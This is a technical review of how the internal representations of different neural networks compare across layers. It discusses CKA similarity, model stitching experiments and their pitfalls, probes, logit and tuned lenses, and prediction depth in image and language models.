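Whether agreement appears to peak at some layer can depend on the measure. Across the Goldfish models' 12 layers, CKA was roughly flat, but accuracy on a retrieval test was highest in layers 6 to 8. For this test, the researchers fitted one rotation per layer from one model's activations to the other's, then checked how often a rotated sentence landed closest to its own translation. Accuracy reached 98.1% for English and French at layer 8, while the average over all 36 pairs at the last layer was 88.7%.

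Rotated activations from one model can also shift another model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues gave a model an English prompt about a country's capital, took the activations at the country's name, rotated them, and substituted them for the activations at a different country's name in another model. The inserted country's capital became more probable in 66–85% of cases, depending on the target language, compared with 76–98% for activations from the target model itself and about 50% for random activations. The paper describes this as flipping the model's answer, but the measure required only that the capital become more probable. The researchers also replaced the activations at every layer from a chosen starting point to the end, so the result can't be attributed to a particular depth.

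Studies of single multilingual models also find that representations of different languages are most alike in the middle layers. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) tested translation retrieval in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 for 1,190 language pairs. The middle layers did best, although average accuracy stayed below 50%. *AlignX* (2025) plotted the activations of LLaMA3 and found that those for different languages converged up to the intermediate layers, then diverged toward the output. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) summarizes recent research as showing shared processing in the middle layers and language-specific structure in the early and late layers.

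Translations separate in the late layers because those layers depend on what the model is trained to output, which for most language models differs between languages. A model has to continue an English sentence with an English word and the German version with a German one. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, translations were most alike in the middle layer and became less alike toward the output. In LaBSE, which its developers trained to give translations similar activations in its last layer, they stayed similar, with average scores of 0.758 in the middle and 0.754 at the end.

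### A picture and its caption

Comparisons between image and language models come closest to the assumed pattern. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) used linear regression to predict an image model's activations for a picture from a language model's activations for its caption, and the reverse. Predictions were poor between the earliest layers and improved in the middle and late layers. The main language models in the study, BLOOM and OpenLLaMA, are now several generations old.

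The improvement was uneven. Even early layers of the language models could predict late layers of the image model, but early layers of the image model predicted no layer of the language models well. A caption names the objects in a picture, whereas an image network must extract them from pixels. Consistent with this, turning the pictures gray or rotating them by 15 degrees didn't lower the scores, but deleting the objects or the background did. Scrambling the caption's words lowered the scores sharply, but only for predictions from image to text.

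Newer models show the same rise. Herbst and colleagues compared DINOv3 with Qwen3-8B and found that the best-matching layers were both more than four fifths of the way through their networks. Agreement peaked before the end, where the two networks produce different kinds of output. Reducing each layer to about 100 main directions of variation preserved most of the overlap, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 units per layer.

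These networks differ in their early layers and agree in later ones, but the early difference is already present in their inputs, which have almost nothing in common on the surface. The later agreement shows that both networks recover some of the same content from those inputs, not that they turn the same inputs into the same answers.

Training the two parts together can make the agreement appear much earlier. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, studied Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer, then adjusted the pixels of an image until its activations at that layer pointed in the same direction. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images for animals, activities or seasons had recognizable features of the concept. However, Gemma 3 passes images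 through a separate network before they reach the language model, so by layer 1 an image has had much more processing than text has.

### A late collapse on test questions

Usama and Chang found a much sharper fall in agreement in late layers than anyone else. They tested 16 open, instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 800 questions, divided equally among school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main results are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, and the two largest models were used to check the effect of scale.

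For each model, Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from a layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly. They treated the first layer where a probe beat chance as the decision point. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average gap from 0.60 to 0.52. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode a question similarly but differ in how they answer it.

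That conclusion depends on the assumption that the boundary marks a decision, and this is doubtful. A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly without detecting the answer itself. For instance, if a model is weak at mathematics, a probe can beat chance just by detecting that a problem is mathematical. Each model also has its own boundary, so the stages after it may start at different relative depths in different models, and comparing layers at mismatched depths lowers the measured similarity.

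| Layers compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Trained models, before the boundary | 0.875 |
| Trained models, after the boundary | 0.274 |
| Trained models, middle layers | 0.944 |
| Trained models, deep layers | 0.917 |
| Trained models, in the test against untrained ones | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

A score of 0.917 for deep layers seems inconsistent with a score of 0.274 for all layers after the boundary. Both could be correct if the two calculations paired or averaged the layers differently, but then the size of the collapse depends on which method is used.

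The results for untrained models cast doubt on the other half of the conclusion, because high early agreement doesn't require any learning. Models with random weights scored 0.864, almost as high as trained models did before the boundary. Nearest-neighbor overlap was higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang infer that a shared design makes models alike and that training makes them less so.

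That inference would be stronger with a comparison between untrained and trained models. Mahner and colleagues compared them for image networks and found that untrained networks resembled one another but hardly resembled trained ones. If the same holds for language models, training replaces the similarity between untrained models with a different kind, and the difference between 0.864 and 0.612 doesn't show how much of this new similarity came from the models' design.

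Even if the late collapse is real, it is weak evidence about networks with the same outputs. The 14 models answered between 24.5% and 70.9% of the questions correctly, so many of their answers must have differed. The models were also instruction-tuned and were answering questions, and Wolfram and Schein saw late layers separate on that kind of input. Wolfram and Schein's result for web text and this one may therefore both be right.

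### Agreement on questions that models get wrong

Usama and Chang also found higher similarity on questions that most models failed. CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models answered correctly, and 0.830 on those that at least ten did. The ordering was the same with neighbor overlap and in a test that included the two largest models. The difference was absent in early layers and largest about nine tenths of the way through the network.

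The effect varied by subject. Similarity was higher on hard questions than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for common misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics it was lower by 0.122. The unweighted average of these four differences is about 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all the questions together. Part of the overall effect may therefore arise because the hard and easy groups contain different mixes of subjects.

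The researchers suggest that hard questions lead models to spread their attention more evenly over the text, which makes their activations more alike. In the six models they tested, attention was more diffuse on harder questions, with absolute correlations of 0.41 to 0.48. They didn't test whether altering the attention changes the similarity, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. For mathematics, they propose that few methods lead to a right answer, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

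In the middle layers, similarity measured by CKA was higher on questions where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on questions where they gave the same answer (0.906). This was true for 83 of the 91 pairs. High similarity in the middle layers therefore doesn't indicate that two language models will give the same answer.

### Removing the shared signal

In the last part of the study, Usama and Chang tested whether models share information about their own correctness, and whether they use it. They trained a probe on one model to predict that model's successes, then used it to predict a second model's successes from the second model's activations. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% when the labels were shuffled and 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. It therefore gained only about three percentage points over a guess that ignores the activations,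 though it beat that guess in 78 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang also don't explain in the method section how a probe with one weight per unit could work on a model with a different number of units.

To test whether models use the directions that best predict correctness, the researchers removed those directions from a layer and counted how many answers changed. On the five questions that all 14 models had answered correctly, 1.5% of answers changed, which would be about one of 70. A larger test covered eight models, with 60 to 100 questions for each, all chosen from questions that at least ten models had answered correctly. The average rate was 5.5%, and individual models ranged from 3% to 7%.

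Usama and Chang call the correctness signal epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present but doesn't affect the answers. The low rates fit that description, but they would also fit a signal that doesn't specify which answer is right, such as one indicating that a question is easy for the model. Removing such a signal need not change the answer. The experiment also removed only what a linear probe could find at a single layer, and the same information may have been available elsewhere. The result shows that this signal contributes little to the answers, but not where in the models the answers are determined.

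### Copies that differ only in their seed

Training one design from several random seeds removes differences in tokenizer, size and data. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, both designs from 2019. They repeated the test of whether a measure can be used to match a layer to the one at the same position in another copy.

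| Measure | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 16% | 7% |
| SVCCA | 50% | 44% |
| Linear CKA | 69% | 61% |
| ITDA | 88% | 89% |

CKA was almost perfect on this test with small convolutional networks. Its lower accuracy here doesn't mean that the copies disagree, because each layer in GPT-2 adds to the running total from the layer before, which makes neighboring layers much alike and easy to confuse. ITDA, the researchers' own method, collects the activations at each layer that it can't rebuild from those it already has, and labels each with the text and token it came from. Two layers count as similar if their collections share many labels. ITDA's success shows that the copies go through distinguishable stages in the same order, but the test doesn't measure at which depth they agree most.

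The outputs of such copies can differ a good deal, which limits how far their last layers could agree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. For a given context, they compared the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that two copies assign to each possible next token $s$:

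$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The copies' predictions start out similar because before training they give every token nearly the same probability. The predictions become more similar between steps 16 and 256, as the copies learn how common each token is, and then diverge until about step 2,000, as the copies learn to use context. After that, copies of the larger models slowly converge again, but copies of the smallest ones finish about as far apart as they began. Each copy's predictions become more accurate throughout training, even while the copies diverge.

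After training, separately trained copies of a model agree well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they differ more on rare tokens than they did before training.

These averages may overstate the typical difference for the largest size because the five seeds Fehlauer and colleagues used included seed 3. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared nine more copies of the 410-million-parameter model and found that seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the rest. Both had sudden jumps in error during training.

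### Which words matter, and at what depth

Models with similar outputs should at least depend on their inputs in similar ways. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) proves a result of this kind about sensitivity, which is how much a model's output scores change when the embedding of one input token changes slightly. Two models with identical outputs for all nearby inputs would have identical sensitivities. The theorem extends this to models whose next-token probabilities are nearly the same, provided both respond smoothly to small changes.

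The theorem concerns the whole mapping from input to output and does not directly constrain any single layer. To study individual layers, the researchers measured how much attention each token receives, weighted by how much each head adds to the residual stream by attending to it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the sensitivities, which makes it a fair but imperfect proxy for them.

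Across 67 open models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, the attention each token received, summed over all heads, had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models. The correlation with the consensus for a different document was 0.02, so the models were responding to the particular text. Among models with the same tokenizer, those with more similar output scores also distributed attention across tokens more similarly.

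The models differed far more in where in the network attention took place than in which words received it. The researchers divided each model's depth into tenths and measured the share of attention in each. For a single model, the profiles from two halves of the documents correlated at 0.99, but profiles from models of different designs correlated at only 0.37. Two language models can therefore rely on the same words in a text but use them at different depths.

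## Can one network's late layers work with another network's early layers?

One network's late layers can usually work with another network's early layers if a small trained layer converts the early layers' activations into a form the late layers can use. Researchers have joined image networks trained from different seeds this way, at every depth, with little loss of accuracy. But they have also joined networks that rely on different evidence, and have replaced a network's early layers with clusters of random numbers. A successful join is therefore weak evidence that two networks share a decision rule, especially when the join is near the output.

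### How stitching works

Model stitching combines the early layers of one network, the sender, with the late layers of another, the receiver. Researchers put a small new layer, the stitch, between the two halves and train only that layer, usually on the receiver's task and with the ordinary labels. They compare the combined network's accuracy with that of the intact receiver on images left out of training.

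Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty. With $h_\ell$ and $g_\ell$ for the parts of a network before and after a cut at layer $\ell$, and $E$ for the error rate, it is

$$\text{penalty}_\ell = \min_{s}\, E\big(g^{\text{rec}}_\ell \circ s \circ h^{\text{send}}_\ell\big) - E\big(g^{\text{rec}}_\ell \circ h^{\text{rec}}_\ell\big)$$

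A penalty of 3% means that replacing the receiver's first $\ell$ layers raises its error by three percentage points. The penalty is negative if the combined network does better than the receiver.

The stitch $s$ has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. In convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a layer that computes weighted sums of the units at each position in the image, with the same weights everywhere, so it can't combine information from different positions. In transformers, they applied the same linear map to each patch.

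Even a simple stitch can connect two networks whose early layers differ. The shape-first network's first layer holds $(3x_1, x_2)$ and the color-first network's holds $(x_1, 3x_2)$, with a CKA of only 0.22 between them. A stitch that triples the color-first network's first unit and divides its second by three reproduces the shape-first network's layer exactly, so the penalty is zero even though the networks sort the pictures in opposite orders.

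To check whether the stitch could replace the sender's learned processing, Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high when they cut late, so the stitch couldn't replace many layers of that processing, but it was low in the early layers, where random weights still preserve much of the image. A successful early stitch is therefore weak evidence of what the sender has learned, unless an untrained sender fails at the same layer.

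### The results of 2021

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and showed that some early layers of a network trained to recognize scenes worked in one trained to recognize objects. Bansal and colleagues used the method more systematically, on pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed. The designs included ResNets of several widths and depths, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. Each pair could be stitched at every layer tested, with penalties of up to about 3%. The result was similar when the two networks had learned from separate sets of images.

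They also stitched networks trained without labels, with a simple classifier added on top, to a fully supervised network. On ImageNet the penalty was at most about 5%. On CIFAR-10 the penalty for one such pair never exceeded 3%, even though its CKA scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. They concluded that the networks differed mostly in directions that don't matter for the classification. The constructed networks with equal outputs and dissimilar hidden layers showed that this is possible, but a low penalty alone doesn't establish it.

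Later papers sometimes misdescribe these results. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) credits Bansal and colleagues with finding that middle layers stitch most successfully, which would mean that late layers stitch less well. Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained on the same task could be stitched at any layer with a penalty close to zero.

The confusion may come from another experiment in the same paper, in which the late layers did work less well. Bansal and colleagues trained senders on less informative labels, either by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 categories into objects and animals or by replacing 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels with random ones. They then stitched these senders to a network trained on the normal labels. Except with completely random labels, the first half of the sender's layers worked as well as the receiver's own, but the later layers did not. A network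 trained only to tell animals from objects can stop distinguishing cats from dogs in its later layers without becoming less accurate. Networks trained on different labels can therefore be compatible in their early layers but not in their late ones, which is the reverse of the assumed pattern.

The amount of training data mattered most for the middle layers. Early layers trained on 5,000 images worked about as well with a receiver as early layers trained on 25,000, but performance fell rapidly with less data when the cut was in the middle layers. In a follow-up, the researchers trained a network on 5,000 images, froze its first three and last three layers, and retrained the rest on the full dataset of 50,000. Its accuracy came within about 2–3% of a network trained entirely on the full dataset, so the last layers had evidently needed less data than the middle ones to become useful.

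### Stitches that should not have worked

Two layers can apparently be stitched together successfully even if they do different jobs. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network to every block of every other, whereas Bansal and colleagues had only joined corresponding layers. They found that the output of a sender's late layers could be fed into a receiver at almost any earlier depth. The combined network could process an image through nearly all of the sender, pass the result to the receiver's early layers, and still classify the image correctly. If stitching worked only between layers that do the same job, a layer should stitch well only to its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbors.

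Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Perhaps only the category remains by the late layers, so the stitch just has to pass it on. Alternatively, the stitch may produce artificial activations that happen to lead to the right answers, much as a specially altered image can cause a classifier to mislabel it. They couldn't distinguish between the two explanations with their measurements.

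Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) raised this puzzle as a direct objection in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They put handwritten digits on colored backgrounds and trained some networks to recognize the digit and others the color. Then they stitched the early layers of a color network to the late layers of a digit network, using images in which each digit always had the same color. The combined network was more accurate than the intact digit network at all five places they cut the networks.

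A stitched network can have zero penalty and still use a different rule from the intact receiver. In the example of circles and squares, suppose the stitch trains only on red circles and blue squares. The sender's layer holds just the color, $x_2$, and the receiver reads the shape from its first unit. A stitch that copies $x_2$ into that unit makes no errors on these pictures, because color and shape always match. But the combined network classifies a red square as a circle, whereas the intact receiver classifies it as a square.

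A color network might still pass on traces of the digit, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a network on plain patches of color and stitched its early layers to the late layers of a network trained on gray digits, with each color assigned to one digit. Accuracy was 100% at every cut. They also replaced the early layers' activations with random numbers, generated by picking a random center for each category and adding noise to it. The digit network's late layers could classify these too.

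Similar stitches worked on larger tasks, but mostly at later cuts. The table gives the percent accuracy of combined ResNet-50 networks. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with misleading textures, which force a network to rely more on shape. The last column gives the accuracy Smith and colleagues required for success.

| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the final classifier | Required |
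|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, ten categories → birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

The birdsong network had learned to recognize ten bird species from images of their recorded songs, but its final classifier could also sort photographs into ten ImageNet categories once a stitch passed it another network's activations.

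These larger tests depart from the 2021 method because the stitch trains on a task that the receiver never learned. Each test was also run only once. But the first experiment with colored digits is closer to the 2021 method, and it has the same problem. It also weakens the idea that a negative penalty identifies the better representation, because accuracy at some cuts rose whether the color network was the sender or the receiver. Even stitching a digit network to itself raised its accuracy on these images.

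### Why late stitches succeed so easily

Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked largely because the senders' activations formed well-separated clusters, one per category. When they made the artificial clusters overlap by adding more noise, accuracy fell.

A little algebra shows why clusters are enough. Suppose the sender's activations for category $c$ all lie at one point $\mu_c$, and the receiver's own activations for it lie at $\nu_c$. If no sender point is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed, there is a linear stitch with a constant term such that

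$$s(\mu_c) = \nu_{\pi(c)} \quad \text{for every } c$$

for any pairing $\pi$ of sender categories with receiver categories. Ten random points in a layer with hundreds of units almost always meet this condition. The stitch works no matter how the sender formed its clusters, and it can connect them to the receiver's categories in any order. Smith and colleagues observed this freedom when they stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch to answer 1 for every 0, 2 for every 1, and so on. This worked especially well in the later layers.

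Trained networks move toward this situation near the output, where neural collapse draws images of the same category together. Early layers haven't yet separated the categories, so the remaining layers still have to sort the images. Even there, a stitch can sometimes produce activations that the receiver sorts as required, as the patches of color showed. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, clustered noise failed at the two earliest cuts, although Smith and colleagues suspect longer training might have made it work.

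At the last hidden layer the test loses almost all connection to the receiver. Only the final classifier remains, which multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$. After a stitch with matrix $S$, the combined scores for a sender activation $z$ are, up to a constant,

$$W(Sz) = (WS)z$$

If the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, $S$ can make $WS$ equal to any matrix. Training the stitch is then the same as training a new linear probe on the sender, and the receiver's weights don't limit the result. The table's figures fit this. At the final classifier, the ImageNet sender reached 74.3%, close to its usual 76.1%, and the Stylized ImageNet sender reached 49.2%, compared with 56.2% with its own classifier.

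### Failures can mislead too

Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, stitched together large vision transformers trained on different data by different methods. In one set of tests, they joined two 24-layer models, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and SigLIP2 (trained on images with text), to classify satellite photographs. Ordinary training of the stitch worked poorly at early cuts. When DINOv2's first two layers fed into SigLIP2's later layers, the combined model classified only 25.1% of the photographs correctly.

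Much of this failure came from how the stitch was trained. An error signal from the final answer has to pass back through all the frozen layers to reach an early stitch. When the researchers trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's final features before training it on the task, accuracy at layer 2 rose to 51.7%. The table shows accuracy, in percent, at three later cuts, using a small two-layer network as the stitch, which is more flexible than a linear map.

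| Combination | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, task training only | 39.4 | 62.3 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, final features first | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| DINOv2 → itself, final features first | 41.5 | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 → itself, final features first | 50.5 | 62.0 | 68.9 |

Accuracy rises with depth when two different models are stitched together, but this is poor evidence that late layers agree more than early ones. Accuracy also rises with depth when a model is stitched to itself, and a model's early layers can't be incompatible with its own late layers. Mai and colleagues suggest that early layers are harder to stitch because they contain features specific to each model's training, while deep layers are more transferable. A more likely explanation is that a trainable layer near the output is better placed to adapt a frozen model to satellite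 photographs.

### Matching activations directly

One response to these problems is to stop training the stitch on the task. In direct matching, the stitch has to reproduce the receiver's own activations at the cut:

$$\min_s \sum_x \big\lVert s(h^{\text{send}}_\ell(x)) - h^{\text{rec}}_\ell(x)\big\rVert$$

The stitch is trained without labels, so it can't learn to produce unusual activations that lead to the right answers. Running its output through the frozen late layers then tests whether the reproduction is good enough.

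Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared direct matching and task training on ten small ResNets and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They stitched each network's layers to one another and checked whether every layer was most similar to itself. This was true of every layer with direct matching, but of only 64% of the ResNet layers and 24% of the transformer layers with task training, where a different layer often worked better than the layer itself.

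They then tested how often each method could identify corresponding layers in copies trained from different seeds. In the ResNets, task training identified the right layer 35% of the time and direct matching 66%. Using only the remaining distance between activations, without the receiver's late layers, raised the rate to 92.5%, close to the 96% for CKA. In the transformers, no method identified more than 35% of the layers.

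Balogh and Jelasity tested task-trained stitches using detectors trained to tell a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors could usually separate the stitched activations from the receiver's own almost perfectly, even when the combined network was highly accurate. Toward the end of the ResNets, they could often do this even when the stitch joined corresponding layers. Stitches of the kind used in 2021 can therefore succeed late in a network by giving the receiver activations unlike those it normally produces. Balogh and Jelasity still consider a failed task-trained stitch good evidence that two layers differ. The experiments with DINOv2 and SigLIP2 suggest that this inference is safe only after ruling out a failure of training.

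Direct matching has also become common in work on language models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found it sufficient for joining models of the same family. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined a transformer based on Pythia with a recurrent model, RWKV. They trained a converter to map both models' activations into a shared space and back. A combination of Pythia's first 5 layers and RWKV's last 27 answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone. But no combination matched the intact Pythia model, and the conditions were favorable, since the two models had the same tokenizer, width and number of layers. The combinations were also much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which the converter had not been trained on.

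### Testing in the reverse direction

Direct matching removes some false agreement, but it still fails for the color and shape networks. On red circles and blue squares, copying color into the shape unit reproduces the receiver's activations perfectly. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, observed the same problem in trained networks. One of their senders had learned from CIFAR-10 images in which an inserted pixel's color revealed the category, and it performed only slightly above chance on normal images. On images with the pixel, its deep layers could still be stitched to a normal network, even with direct matching.

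Their proposed test also asks whether the receiver ignores the same differences between images as the sender does. It works in three steps.

1. For each training image $x$, start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for $x$. Call the result $x'$.
2. Train the stitch on these artificial images, so that the combined network reproduces the intact receiver's response to $x'$.
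3. Measure on ordinary test images how well the combined network agrees with the receiver.

In the second step, the stitch minimizes

$$\sum_x d\big(g^{\text{rec}}_\ell(s(h^{\text{send}}_\ell(x'))),\ f^{\text{rec}}(x')\big), \qquad h^{\text{send}}_\ell(x') \approx h^{\text{send}}_\ell(x)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. To a sender that registers only color, a red square is as good as a red circle, so $x'$ could be either. The shape network responds to the two differently. The stitch therefore receives contradictory targets for the same activation and can't learn a consistent translation. If both networks ignored the same things, the artificial images would lead to much the same stitch as the real ones. The receiver's responses are essential to this test. Training on the original labels would hide the disagreement, because $x'$ keeps the label of $x$.

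Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four kinds of sender to one receiver, a CIFAR-10 network. With the standard method, all four agreed well with the receiver in the deep layers. With the new test, agreement fell as the senders became less like the receiver. It was highest when the sender was the receiver itself, lower for a copy trained from another seed, and lower still for a network first trained without labels. For the sender that relied on the inserted pixel, agreement quickly dropped to chance. The test also made stitches much less likely to exploit inserted pixels that neither network had seen in training.

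Agreement under this test mostly declined with depth. This fits the decline in similarity between separately trained image networks, but part of the drop in agreement follows from how the test works. An early layer discards little, so an artificial image that matches its activations must closely resemble the original. A late layer discards much more, so more images can match the original's activations in one network but not in the other.

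The test may also be too strict. The artificial images start as noise and can look unlike anything in the training data, so two networks might disagree about them while using the same evidence in every real photograph. Networks trained to resist small malicious changes to images agreed with each other more than ordinary networks did, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from quirks of ordinary training. In one large vision transformer, a version of the test failed even when the sender and receiver were the same network. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no known true similarity to check their results against, and they tested only image classifiers.

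### What early and late stitches reveal about the rule

When the networks are joined at an early layer, most of the receiver's layers still run. If a trained sender succeeds where an untrained one fails, the trained sender's early layers provide information that the receiver's late layers can use. The sender itself may use that information differently, since even networks with identical hidden layers can read out different properties.

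A successful late stitch shows that the sender has already separated the categories. The receiver's remaining layers may do little more than label the clusters, which they can do equally well whether the clusters are based on shape, based on color or generated at random. So the stitch can't show that the two networks share a rule. It is also evidence against placing the whole rule in the late layers, because the distinctions that determine the answer were made before the cut.

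It is more revealing to test which parent the combined network follows on inputs where the two disagree. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied this idea to language models before and after fine-tuning. Both versions start from the same weights, so their layers can be joined without a stitch. In the 32-layer model Apertus, the base version could make a distinction in a test about authorship that the fine-tuned version handled worse. Replacing only the base version's first 8 layers with fine-tuned ones abolished this ability. Finer cuts showed that the change built up over layers 3 to 8, and over layers 1 to 14 in another model, OLMo 2. The early weights were therefore enough to transfer the difference, but the paper cautions that this doesn't show the difference is computed there, since the early layers may only alter a signal that later layers use to form the judgment.

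## At which layer can a network's answer first be read?

A language model's answer to a short question usually becomes readable between the middle of the network and about four fifths of the way through. An image classifier's answer can be readable much earlier, for some pictures almost at the input. These locations are approximate because they depend on the input and on how researchers read the layer.

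### Three ways to read a layer

Researchers train a linear probe to take a weighted sum of the activations $h_\ell$ for each possible answer $c$, add a constant, and pick the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \arg\max_c\,\big(w_c^{\top}h_\ell + b_c\big)$$

A linear probe can miss information that a layer holds in nonlinear form. If a layer holds $(x_1, x_2)$ for shape and color, no linear probe can separate blue circles and red squares from red circles and blue squares, because each pair lies at opposite corners of a square in the $(x_1, x_2)$ plane.

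Linear probes can also make an answer seem readable too early. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) fitted a linear probe to the first convolutional layer of VGG16, and it classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. In the standard design that layer has 65,536 units, more than the 50,000 training images, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels. A probe's accuracy therefore means little unless it is measured on inputs left out of the fit.

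A nearest-neighbor probe has no weights to fit. It finds the $k$ training inputs with the closest activations at that layer and takes their most common label. Because it depends on how the layer groups inputs, it can miss information that a linear probe recovers easily. The first layer of the color-first network holds $(x_1, 3x_2)$, from which a linear probe can classify every shape correctly. But each picture is closest to the one with the same color and the other shape, as the red circle is to the red square, so a probe that uses one neighbor from the other three pictures gets every shape wrong.

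The logit lens works on language models and needs no training. A language model ends with an output stage that normalizes the last layer's activations, multiplies them by a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token, and converts the scores to probabilities. The lens applies this stage to an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so reading layer $\ell$ this way means assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. The lens misses information in directions that the output stage doesn't use. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

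*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover the right answer from a network that outputs a wrong one. Qwen3-8B had to count the animals of one kind in each passage. Linear probes on the activations averaged over the animal words recovered the count almost perfectly at every layer tested. Yet at the last layer, where the output stage reads the final token, the correct digit had a median rank of about 55,000 among 152,000 tokens. The directions that carried the count were almost perpendicular to the output stage's directions for digits.

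### Lenses that read ahead

The tuned lens is meant to correct for differences in format between layers. For each layer, researchers fit a linear map and a constant that bring the output stage's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) used both lenses to trace how a model gets from "best" to "worst" when completing a phrase. The relevant steps were visible only in layers 9 to 11 with the raw logit lens but from layer 3 with the tuned lens, so changing the lens can move the first readable layer by six layers in the same network.

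An earlier reading isn't always better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns that maps trained to match the final output can hide intermediate steps, and that the tuned lens tends to skip them. The map may have learned to predict what the later layers will do. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the raw lens instead because they wanted to know how close each layer was to a state that the output stage could read directly.

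The two lenses produce different kinds of early guesses. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the top guesses in early layers were mostly common tokens with the tuned lens, but mostly rarer ones with the raw lens. It attributes the rarer tokens to the raw lens failing to decode those layers.

The Jacobian lens, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* credits to Gurnee and colleagues, replaces $h_\ell$ in the formula with $J_\ell h_\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the last layer, and it is not trained to match the answer. The raw logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

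### Prediction depth

Finding the answer at one layer doesn't show that it has settled. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first in the middle of a network. Prediction depth avoids this problem because it is the earliest layer from which every reading matches the final answer.

Suppose a five-layer network labels two pictures "dog", and a probe on each layer gives these readings.

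| Picture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in daylight | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | 2 |
| Animal in shadow | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog | 4 |

The second picture has a depth of 4 even though the first reading was already "dog", because the reading changed afterward. Gong and colleagues found that 15.8% of TabPFN-3's predictions made a similar detour, leaving the final class and later returning to it. The average depth of the two pictures is 3, but neither settles at layer 3. Prediction depth also does not depend on whether the network's answer is right. If the animal in shadow is a cat, the second picture still has a depth of 4, even though the probes on layers 2 and 3 had read it correctly.

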